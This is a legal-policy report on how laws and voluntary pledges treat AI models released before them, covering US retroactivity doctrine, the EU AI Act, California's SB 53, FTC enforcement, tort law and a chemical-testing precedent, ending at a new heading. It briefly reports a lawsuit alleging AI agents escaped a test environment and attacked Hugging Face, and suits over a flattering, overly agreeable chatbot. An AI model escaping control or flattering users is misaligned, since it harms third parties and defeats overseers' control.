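The main American test for whether a law applies to earlier events comes from the Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A woman had sued her employer over harassment at work. The law at the time gave her no compensation, but in 1991 Congress passed a statute that let victims of discrimination claim damages. She argued that the statute should cover the earlier harassment, and the Court disagreed.

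Under the test, a court first checks whether Congress expressly stated which events a statute covers. If it didn't, the court asks whether the statute "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". A statute does this if it takes away rights people had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct, or imposes new duties on completed transactions. Courts presume that Congress did not intend such an effect. But a statute is not retroactive merely because it upsets plans people made under the old law.

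Congress can override the presumption in civil matters by clearly stating that a law applies retroactively, and the Court called the remaining constitutional obstacles "modest". However, the Constitution flatly prohibits retroactive penal laws.

In *Fernandez-Vargas v. Gonzales* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to conduct that began before a law took effect and continued afterward. Humberto Fernandez-Vargas had re-entered the United States illegally in 1982. A stricter deportation law took effect in 1997, and the government later used it to remove him. He argued that the law could not apply to someone who had re-entered before it existed. The Court held that the law applied because he had chosen to stay after 1997, although he could have left at any time, and not because of "a past act that he is helpless to undo". The Court added that Congress had given people in his position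 six months' warning.

This reasoning applies fairly well to the developer that released a hosted model in March without outside testing. Suppose a law passed in July requires outside tests for every model on sale from January. The duty arises from selling the model in January, and the developer can either commission the tests or stop selling. A law that fined the developer for launching the model untested in March would be retroactive.

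The comparison is imperfect because Fernandez-Vargas had been breaking the law all along, and the Court saw no reason to protect "continuous lawbreakers", whereas the developer did nothing illegal in March. A court might be more sympathetic to a company that had signed long contracts relying on the old rules. Even so, a duty on continued supply will usually pass the test, especially if lawmakers give companies time to prepare.

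Open-weight models are a harder case. A law can order a developer to stop offering a download, since that concerns future conduct. But a law that made the developer liable for copies people had downloaded before it passed would look much more like a new consequence for something the developer had already done.

Similarly, a new EU rule normally applies to the future effects of a situation that began under the old rule, but not to a situation that has already closed. EU lawmakers can also write specific terms for older products, as they did in the AI Act.

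### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models and AI systems separately. A system is a model plus the parts that let people use it, such as an interface. The Act's *Article 111* sets the rules for models and systems that were on the market before the relevant duties began. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that postponed several of the Act's deadlines, amended this article. The changes have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

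| Existing product | On the market before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| System used for a banned practice | Any date | Compliance since 2 February 2025, or since 2 December 2026 for the newest bans |
| High-risk system for a sensitive use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing under the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | The same |
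| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030, even without a change |
| Component of certain large EU databases and IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Marked output by 2 December 2026 |

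The European Commission, which enforces parts of the Act, confirms in its FAQ that the bans apply to AI systems regardless of release date. The bans cover practices such as social scoring and, with exceptions for medicine and safety, reading people's emotions at work or school.

The newest bans cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban on using a system to make this material clearly applies to old systems, but the ban on supplying one is a little less clear. The Omnibus limits it to placing a system on the market or putting it into service. In EU law, "placing on the market" normally means making a product available for the first time, so the supplier of an app launched in 2025 might argue that it did this before the ban. But under the Omnibus, suppliers are also expected to correct misuse that people report, which they can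 only do after launch.

Older high-risk systems get the most lenient treatment. The main requirements, such as managing risks, keeping logs and arranging human oversight, are change-triggered duties, which apply to these systems only if their designs undergo "significant changes" after the relevant date.

The exemption also covers copies that a company has not yet sold. According to the Omnibus, the date of the first unit determines whether every later unit of the same type and model is exempt. Suppose a company lawfully sells a CV-screening program to its first customer in November 2027, a month before the duties for such programs begin. It could still sell the program to new employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

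This exemption protects customers from losing a product they rely on, but it also rewards companies for launching just before the deadline and leaving the product unchanged afterwards. A company might even hesitate to make a safety improvement for fear that regulators would call it a significant change. The Omnibus also enlarged the exempt group by postponing the duties. A hiring system launched in spring 2027 would have had to comply under the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, but is now exempt.

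Lawmakers were stricter with systems intended for public authorities, such as a program that helps officials decide who receives a benefit. Suppliers and users of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Commission's answers give the deadline for these systems as 31 December 2030, but the Act sets that date for the large EU databases and IT systems.

Companies with older generators of synthetic content had much less time. The Commission had proposed giving them six months to mark their output so that software could detect it as artificial, and lawmakers settled on four. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the extra time does not apply to other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people.

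The EU deadline suggests that the White House's July 2023 pledge didn't need to permanently exempt older generators from watermarking, at least hosted ones.

### Two years for older general-purpose models

The models behind products such as ChatGPT come under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

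Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Throughout the model's life, they must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a date the Omnibus left unchanged. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the same timetable and adds that the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

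A hosted model can be retired before the two years are up. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and is due to remove it from its API in January 2027, more than six months before the catch-up date. If no partner keeps offering the model in Europe, OpenAI will probably never have to bring it into compliance. The catch-up date mainly matters for models that stay in service unusually long and for open-weight models that their developers still offer for download.

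A developer that trains a 2024 model further in 2026 seems to keep the 2027 deadline. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as work on the same model, even after launch. A new main training run would produce a new model, presumably even if the company sold it under the old name.

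This broad definition sensibly prevents a developer from treating each small update as a separate model and from arguing that its duties ended with the previous version. However, it also allows a model from before August 2025 to change a great deal while keeping its original deadline. High-risk systems, by contrast, lose their exemption if they change significantly.

The Seoul pledge and the EU AI Act both refer to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can fall behind without changing. The Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations partly solves this problem, because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't fall when a competitor releases a better one. A developer can still try to show that its model doesn't match the leaders, but it has to give the Commission evidence, whereas under the Seoul pledge the company can judge this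 for itself.

#### When a developer can't redo the training

Some duties concern choices a developer made years ago. The developer may not have kept full records of its training data, for example, or may have collected text in a way its new copyright policy would forbid. It could retrain the model from scratch, which can cost as much as building a new one, or try "unlearning", which means altering a finished model to remove the influence of particular data.

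The European Commission's guidelines do not require developers to retrain older models or make them unlearn data where past actions can't be redone, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The developer must then disclose the gap and justify it in its copyright policy and training summary. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, notes that the final version is more explicit about which requirements apply to older models.

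This is a fair compromise because it asks companies to give an honest account of what they did without asking them to change it. It's close to the frank comparison with a later standard that a company could offer under a strictly retroactive pledge. But the public may have to wait for that account, since training summaries for existing models aren't due until 2 August 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

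The allowance also appears narrow. Developers have to record their gaps in documents about copyright and training content, which suggests that the Commission had those duties in mind. The passage does not excuse the developer of an older model with systemic risk from assessing what the model can do now, which doesn't require the old training records. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

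#### Does signing the Code of Practice bring the date forward?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Commission then focuses on whether they follow the code, and may count their efforts in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to explain how else they comply, and may face more requests for information.

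Signing the code does not seem to move the deadline for older models. The Commission's guidelines describe the effects of signing in some detail and set no earlier date for signatories' existing models. The code is meant to help companies demonstrate compliance, and they have no need to do that for a duty that isn't yet due. A signatory could choose to apply the code to its 2024 models straight away, and might find this easier than running two sets of procedures.

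### California: a report for new or changed models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and, as ZwillGen notes, took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the EU's rules, it sets no catch-up date for existing models. Some of its duties arise when a developer releases a model, while others apply to the developer's models in general.

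The law covers fewer models than the AI Act. The National Law Review explains that the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The best-known duty is to publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must publish one when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an older one. A developer that keeps selling an unchanged model from 2025 does not have to publish a report for it. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the trigger as making the model available to a third party, so the duty depends on release rather than training.

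Much depends on how developers read the word "substantially", since a developer might in good faith have decided that it didn't cover an update like the one that caused GPT-4o to flatter people.

Other parts of SB 53 have no such limit. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Since the word "new" is missing, the framework presumably must also cover older models above the threshold. However, it must address security for "unreleased" model weights, and the White House pledge uses the same ambiguous word.

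Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists further duties that don't depend on a launch. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an unchanged model from 2025 caused such an incident in 2027, the developer would have to report it, even though the law never required a transparency report on that model. SB 53 also bans certain false statements about risk, and this ban may cover what a company says about an old model.

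### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the California law it builds on, it requires large developers to publish their safety practices, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It probably treats existing models much as California's law does, so developers would have to report incidents involving an unchanged model but would not have to file the reports tied to a release.

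Congress has passed no comparable law, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which alone would not affect models already on sale. But all three would let the government block dangerous models, which could include existing ones if the final wording allows it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Under the *Landgraf* presumption, that liability would normally cover harm from conduct after the law took effect, which an older model could cause as easily as a new one.

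### Three models under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue offers three hosted models in both California and the EU, released in June 2024, September 2025 and March 2026. Suppose also that each needed more than 10²⁶ operations to train, though that is probably high for a 2024 model. A model trained with fewer operations would fall outside SB 53 but could still come under the EU rules. The developer also sells each model as a chatbot, so the EU's marking rule applies.

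| Date | June 2024 model | September 2025 model | March 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | No duties yet under either law | EU model duties apply; SB 53 not yet in effect | EU model duties apply; California transparency report due |
| 1 January 2026 | California framework and incident duties begin; no transparency report | The same | Not yet released |
| 2 August 2026 | EU model duties still not due | Commission can impose fines | Commission can impose fines |
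| 2 December 2026 | Chatbot must mark its output in the EU | The same | The same |
| 2 August 2027 | EU model duties due | Already due | Already due |

The developer of the September 2025 model had to assess its risks under EU law from the day of release. Because the model predates California's rules, the state requires no transparency report unless the developer substantially modifies it. Customers in California can still benefit from the European assessment because the company runs the same model in both places, but the company may not have to publish everything it gives the Commission.

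Suppose the developer substantially modifies the June 2024 model in October 2026. California requires a transparency report when the new version goes on sale. The EU still treats it as the same model, so the developer has until August 2027 to meet its EU duties, which would apply even if the model had not changed.

If the developer instead leaves the 2024 model unchanged and withdraws it in July 2027, it will never have to publish the transparency report California requires and will probably never have to publish the EU's training summary. People could have used the model for three years by then. A pledge could commit the developer to publishing both documents now, since neither law prevents early compliance.

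## Can anyone enforce a pledge for a model released before it?

If a company pledged to publish those documents early and then didn't, no regulator could fine it just for breaking its word. But a broken pledge can mislead customers, breach a contract or serve as evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Courts can also hear lawsuits over harm from an older model even if the company never promised anything about it.

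### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, using what each had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own documents gave enough evidence. Two of the researchers scored each company independently and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

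The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Every company had reported on what its models could do, which also helps market them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for all the dangers listed in the pledge.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

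A company can keep its promise and still get a low score. It may guard its model weights well but say little about how, since the details would help a thief. The signatories never agreed to publish evidence, apart from the promise on public reporting. A high score isn't strong evidence that a company kept its promise, either. Most companies scored 100% on watermarking, many of them because they made no images or audio to watermark.

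The study did not distinguish existing models from new ones. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024, which in most cases was presumably newer than the pledge. The scores therefore can't show whether companies treated older models worse. The researchers also searched for actions since the start of 2023, so a company might have earned a point for something it did before it signed.

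Wang and colleagues' main criticism is that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises or tell the public about progress. They suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Without such a report, anyone who wants to enforce a pledge first has to find out whether the company kept it.

### Misleading the customer

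The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The FTC (2016) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and to affect their decisions about a product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper on AI products that don't work.

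A broken promise can meet this test. The FTC's general policy on deception lists "failure to perform promised services" among its examples. The agency has also told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. A company could reply that it made its White House pledge to the government, and that hardly anyone chose a chatbot because of it. That reply is weaker if the company repeats the pledge on the chatbot's sales page.

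Deception law holds a company only to what it said or implied, so the pledge's scope clause matters. Suppose the developer that released a model in March makes a pledge in July that covers only later releases, and outside experts never test the March model. If the developer advertises in December that outside experts test "all our models", the FTC could act on that false claim. If the developer says this only of "our new models", it has made no false claim about the March model.

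A harder case is a sales page for the March model that adds, "We have signed the White House safety commitments." This is true, but a reasonable customer might well conclude that the commitments cover that model. The company could avoid the problem by adding that the model predates the pledge, which would inform customers but not make the model safer. The FTC can seek a court order to stop a deceptive practice, but a company could often comply by dropping the claim, without testing the model.

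The FTC's use of this power has limits. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, argued in 2026 that liability for deception ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise. It was objecting to a proposal to treat some chatbot answers as deceptive, but the point also applies to vague pledges. The FTC's case against Workado concerned a much more precise claim. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the company had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent accurate", and independent testing found it far less accurate. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "proactively manage the risks of AI".

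In the FTC's view, a company that sells a product also implicitly claims that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold. This claim covers an existing model whether or not the company has signed a pledge, but the standard is fairly low. The March model might be fit for drafting letters and still give dangerous answers about pathogens.

### The investigations of October 2026

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and by mid-October had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The document demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. They do not establish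 that either company broke the law, but investigators could use the evidence to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

States have their own consumer protection laws, and some have already sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that they marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that the company misled consumers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue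 OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the entire industry. No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

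In these suits, the states are asking courts to order changes to ChatGPT, as well as penalties and damages. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months before the first White House pledge, and the states' reported claims don't depend on that pledge. If the states win, a court could require changes to a product that the pledge's scope clause would have excluded.

### False statements under SB 53

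California's SB 53 goes further than general consumer law by specifically regulating what AI developers say about severe risks. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer may not say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither rule covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

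These rules don't use the word "new", so they apply to statements about any model powerful enough to count as a frontier model under the law. Suppose a developer said in December 2026 that its safeguards against biological weapons were running on a 2025 model, and knew they were not. It would be in serious legal trouble even if the model was already on sale when the law took effect, because it made the statement afterwards.

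The rules also define catastrophic risk narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as expert-level help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A false claim that an old model treats job applicants fairly would fall outside the rule on catastrophic risk, though ordinary consumer law might cover it.

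SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promises a fresh risk assessment of every public model twice a year, the developer breaks the law by skipping its older models. But a developer can presumably avoid this liability for its more ambitious promises by putting them in a separate document. OpenAI, for example, has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, the latter of which explains how it meets its legal duties.

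Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. Companies may respond to the rule by saying less about risk, which would leave the public worse informed about both old and new models.

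A company can still rewrite its framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification. SB 53 has partly changed this by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days. They don't need anyone's approval, so a developer could drop a promise about older models as long as it published its reasons.

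### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled the public by saying that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

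The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The case has just begun, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

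The suit concerns models that OpenAI was testing, so it has little direct bearing on models already on sale. The complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but removes them during experiments. But if the court holds that general assurances about monitoring are specific enough to mislead people, the same could be true of assurances about a model that has been in use for two years.

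The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. A public nuisance claim is about interference with the rights of the community at large, and the state can bring one without showing that anyone broke a promise. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies in place.

### Writing the pledge into a contract

A customer with enough bargaining power can make a pledge enforceable by writing it into a contract. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise toxicology reports and renews its contract in August. It could require the developer to have outside experts test the model by December and to report any serious new flaw within ten days. If the developer missed a deadline, the hospital could claim for its losses or perhaps end the contract. These terms would apply even if the model was released before the pledge, because the contract would name the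 model.

The hospital would have to word the contract carefully. If it said only that the developer "will comply with its public safety commitments", the scope clause would apply too, and the promise might not cover the hospital's model. The contract should also specify which version of the commitments applies, since the developer may rewrite them during the contract.

Most people can't negotiate like this. A chatbot subscriber accepts standard terms, which usually limit the company's liability. Contracts also give little protection to people who aren't party to them. If the model helps a criminal poison someone, the victim generally can't sue over a promise the developer made to a hospital.

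Governments are better placed than subscribers to enforce a pledge, because they are large customers and, as regulators, can grant things companies want. In October 2025 California negotiated with OpenAI over its reorganisation plan. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions meant to ensure, among other things, that the company would prioritise safety. But federal contracts can weaken enforcement, because California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

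### Harm from a model nobody made promises about

Someone injured by a model may be able to sue without relying on a pledge. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, didn't take it and caused the harm as a result. A product liability case usually depends on whether the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. A company can lose either kind of case even if it signed no pledge or kept every pledge it made. It also can't reduce its duties to strangers by pledging to be careful with only some of its models.

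These rules also create few problems with retroactivity. Companies already had to take reasonable care when the developer released its model in March, so a court would not be applying a new law to an old release.

The injured person would face other difficulties. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. It can also be hard to prove that a model caused an injury when a person read its advice and decided to follow it. Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots, according to Duball. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* is more optimistic, at least about AI that doesn't work, because such cases resemble other product failures that the law can already handle.

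Courts often judge a product's design by what the maker knew, or should have known, when it sold the product. But the developer of a hosted model, unlike a carmaker, runs its product for every request. An injured person could therefore argue that a developer supplying a model in December should meet December's standard of care, even if it released the model in March. This argument seems good, but courts haven't settled it. It is weaker for an open-weight model that the victim or someone else downloaded in March.

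#### Warning people after the sale

Some US states recognise a duty to warn customers about a danger that the maker discovers only after selling the product. Courts there generally consider how serious the risk is, whether the maker can identify the people at risk, whether they are likely to know of the danger already, and whether a warning would reach them in time to be useful.

The developer of a hosted model could fairly easily meet a duty to warn users about problems found after release. If researchers showed in September that a model released in March often gives the wrong dose of a common medicine, the developer could email its business customers and put a notice in the chatbot the same day. With an open-weight model, a warning on the download page might never reach people who had downloaded the files months earlier.

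A duty to warn is much less demanding than a duty to withdraw. American courts have been reluctant to make companies recall products unless a regulator has ordered it. However, a company that voluntarily recalls a product may be liable if it does so carelessly. A firm promise to withdraw dangerous models might therefore expose a company to claims it wouldn't otherwise face, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

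### Does a pledge show what reasonable care requires?

Suppose the March model injures someone in November, four months after the company pledged to have outsiders test its new models. The victim's lawyer could use the pledge against the company, because by signing it the company accepted that outside testing was useful and affordable, and it still hadn't had outsiders test the model most of its customers were using.

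The company could use the same document in its defence. It might point out that its main competitors had signed the same text, that the White House had negotiated it, and that all of them had limited it to new models. If nobody in the industry was re-testing old models, the company could say it had been as careful as anyone else.

Courts usually treat industry practice as relevant but not conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless. The defence would also have to explain why the model's age made testing less worthwhile. It may have a good explanation, for example that the company was about to replace the model and had assigned its testers to the successor. Saying that the pledge didn't require testing is a poor answer, because the court, not the pledge's drafters, decides what care the company owed.

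The victim's lawyer might also have better evidence than the pledge. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice". A company whose own framework covers existing models would struggle to argue that nobody could expect it to examine them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so Brookings, the Washington think tank, may overstate what the law does for victims when it describes the law's standard on catastrophic risk as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

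The position is different if the injury happened in May, before the pledge. American courts generally don't let an injured person prove negligence by pointing to safety measures the company took afterwards, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. A promise to take such measures may not count as one, and lawyers can sometimes use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible. Still, the rule weakens one possible reason for excluding existing models from a pledge, which is the fear that people already harmed by an old model could use a promise to repair it as an admission of fault.

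### Is "morally binding" enough?

President Trump's answer is that companies can largely police themselves. When he called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from developers, according to Duball. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He didn't mention the FTC, which subpoenaed two of the signatories about two weeks later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord more modestly, as a start.

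There is a reasonable case for relying on reputation. AI companies depend on large customers, investors and scarce researchers, all of whom can leave. Anthropic was presenting itself to investors for a stock market listing on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, and a company in that position has good reason to avoid a public scandal. Reputational pressure can also work faster than a court, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

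Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects this view. He told NPR that the harm can only be reduced through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, which he says harms the American people. A private class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is testing the liability part of that approach, alleging that the attack broke California's law on unauthorised access to computers.

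Pascal has the better argument about existing models. A company's reputation suffers only from failures that people hear about, and journalists cover a launch far more than the second year of a cheap model that businesses use to fill in forms. Customers may also push a company in the wrong direction. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, people who wanted the model back threatened the company's reputation, and it gave in within a day.

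## How have other industries dealt with products sold before a rule?

American regulators have had to decide what to do about older chemicals, cars, medicines, coal plants and nuclear reactors. Companies made a voluntary promise in the first two cases below, and the government set the terms in the other three.

| Case | Products covered | Who had to act | Deadline | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
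| Chemical data pledge, 1998 | About 2,800 chemicals already on sale | Companies that volunteered | End of 2004 | The companies |
| Automatic braking pledge, 2016 | New cars only | 20 carmakers | September 2022 | The carmakers and presumably their customers |
| Drug review under a 1962 law | Drugs approved from 1938 to 1962 | The drug regulator, using the makers' evidence | Panels finished in 1969, but some cases were still open in 2022 | The government for the panels, the makers for the evidence |
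| Clean Air Act, 1970 | New coal plants, with older ones exempt | Builders of new plants | None for an older plant unless its owner upgraded it | The builders |
| Nuclear backfit rule | Reactors that already have a permit or licence | The regulator, which must justify a change, and then the owner | Set case by case | The owner for the change, the regulator for the analysis |

### Chemicals: a pledge on products already on sale

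The closest precedent for a pledge on existing AI models is the High Production Volume Challenge, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1998 with two industry associations and an advocacy group, the Environmental Defense Fund. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began reviewing them in 1979. By 2006 it had ordered tests on fewer than 200, according to *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), Senate testimony from Congress's audit office. Before ordering a test, the EPA had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. The EPA often couldn't show this without the data it wanted from the test.

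The agency therefore asked companies to volunteer to "sponsor" chemicals that were made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. A sponsor had to gather basic data on a chemical's toxicity and environmental behaviour, fill any gaps, and submit the results for publication by the end of 2004. More than 190 companies signed up early, for over 1,100 chemicals. The EPA planned to order tests on any chemical that still had no sponsor after 1 December 1999, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*.

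*High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007), the advocacy group's final report card, counted 2,782 chemicals on the original list. The EPA removed 425, mostly because companies no longer made enough of them, and governments took on another 193. Companies sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88%, which left 265 "orphans" without a sponsor. The EPA's *Basic Information* puts the number of sponsored chemicals higher, at more than 2,200, probably because it includes 373 that were not on the original list.

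Companies were much slower to deliver the data than to promise it. In July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, 940 of the 1,899 sponsored chemicals still lacked a final set of data, and 384 lacked even a first submission. First submissions also got worse, with their average grade from the Environmental Defense Fund falling from 3.4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006 on a four-point scale.

The government was slower still with the orphans. It proposed tests for 37 of them in December 2000 and took more than five years to issue a final rule, which covered only 17. EPA's third rule, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (October 2011), covered 15 of the 29 chemicals the agency had proposed. EPA dropped most of the others because companies now made less of them or fewer people were exposed. Denison and Tracy (2012), in *No orphan left behind*, described a last batch of 45 still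 waiting for a rule more than 13 years after the launch. The agency could not justify ordering tests on 22 of these, so it proposed only that companies notify it before putting them to a significant new use.

Even so, companies had submitted what they considered final data on 959 chemicals by mid-2007, nearly five times as many as the EPA had ordered tested since 1979. The pledge worked better than the weak law it was meant to make up for. But a company that refused to join had little to fear, because it faced only that law.

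The programme shows that competitors will sometimes sign a pledge on products they already sell, even a great many of them. It probably helped that they promised information and didn't have to change or recall anything. Much of the information also existed already. Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required data, and they released over 8,100 previously unpublished studies. An AI developer may also have unpublished test results for its older models, which it could release as easily for an open-weight model as for a hosted one.

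Other features of the programme apply less well to AI. A chemical doesn't change, so a sound toxicity study from 1985 is still useful, whereas a model's test results can soon go out of date. Chemical companies often made the same products, so they formed more than 100 consortia to share the cost of studying them. An AI model usually has only one developer, though that developer has far fewer products to examine.

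Chemical companies also saved money by grouping similar substances and using data on one to estimate the hazards of another. The EPA or the Environmental Defense Fund disagreed with the company's justification for nearly half of the groupings they reviewed. Anthropic similarly uses tests of its strongest model to draw conclusions about weaker ones. The disagreements over chemicals are a good reason to let outsiders check such reasoning about models.

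The list of chemicals was based on production in 1990, so by 2002 it was missing hundreds of chemicals whose production had since passed a million pounds a year. The industry set up a second voluntary programme for 574 of them, but companies had sponsored only 231 by July 2007. A fixed list of AI models would go out of date much faster. Some models on it would also have no sponsor, such as an open-weight model whose developer has closed or never signed the pledge. Outsiders could still test a copy of that model, but they might have nobody to send the results to.

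### Cars: a pledge on new products only

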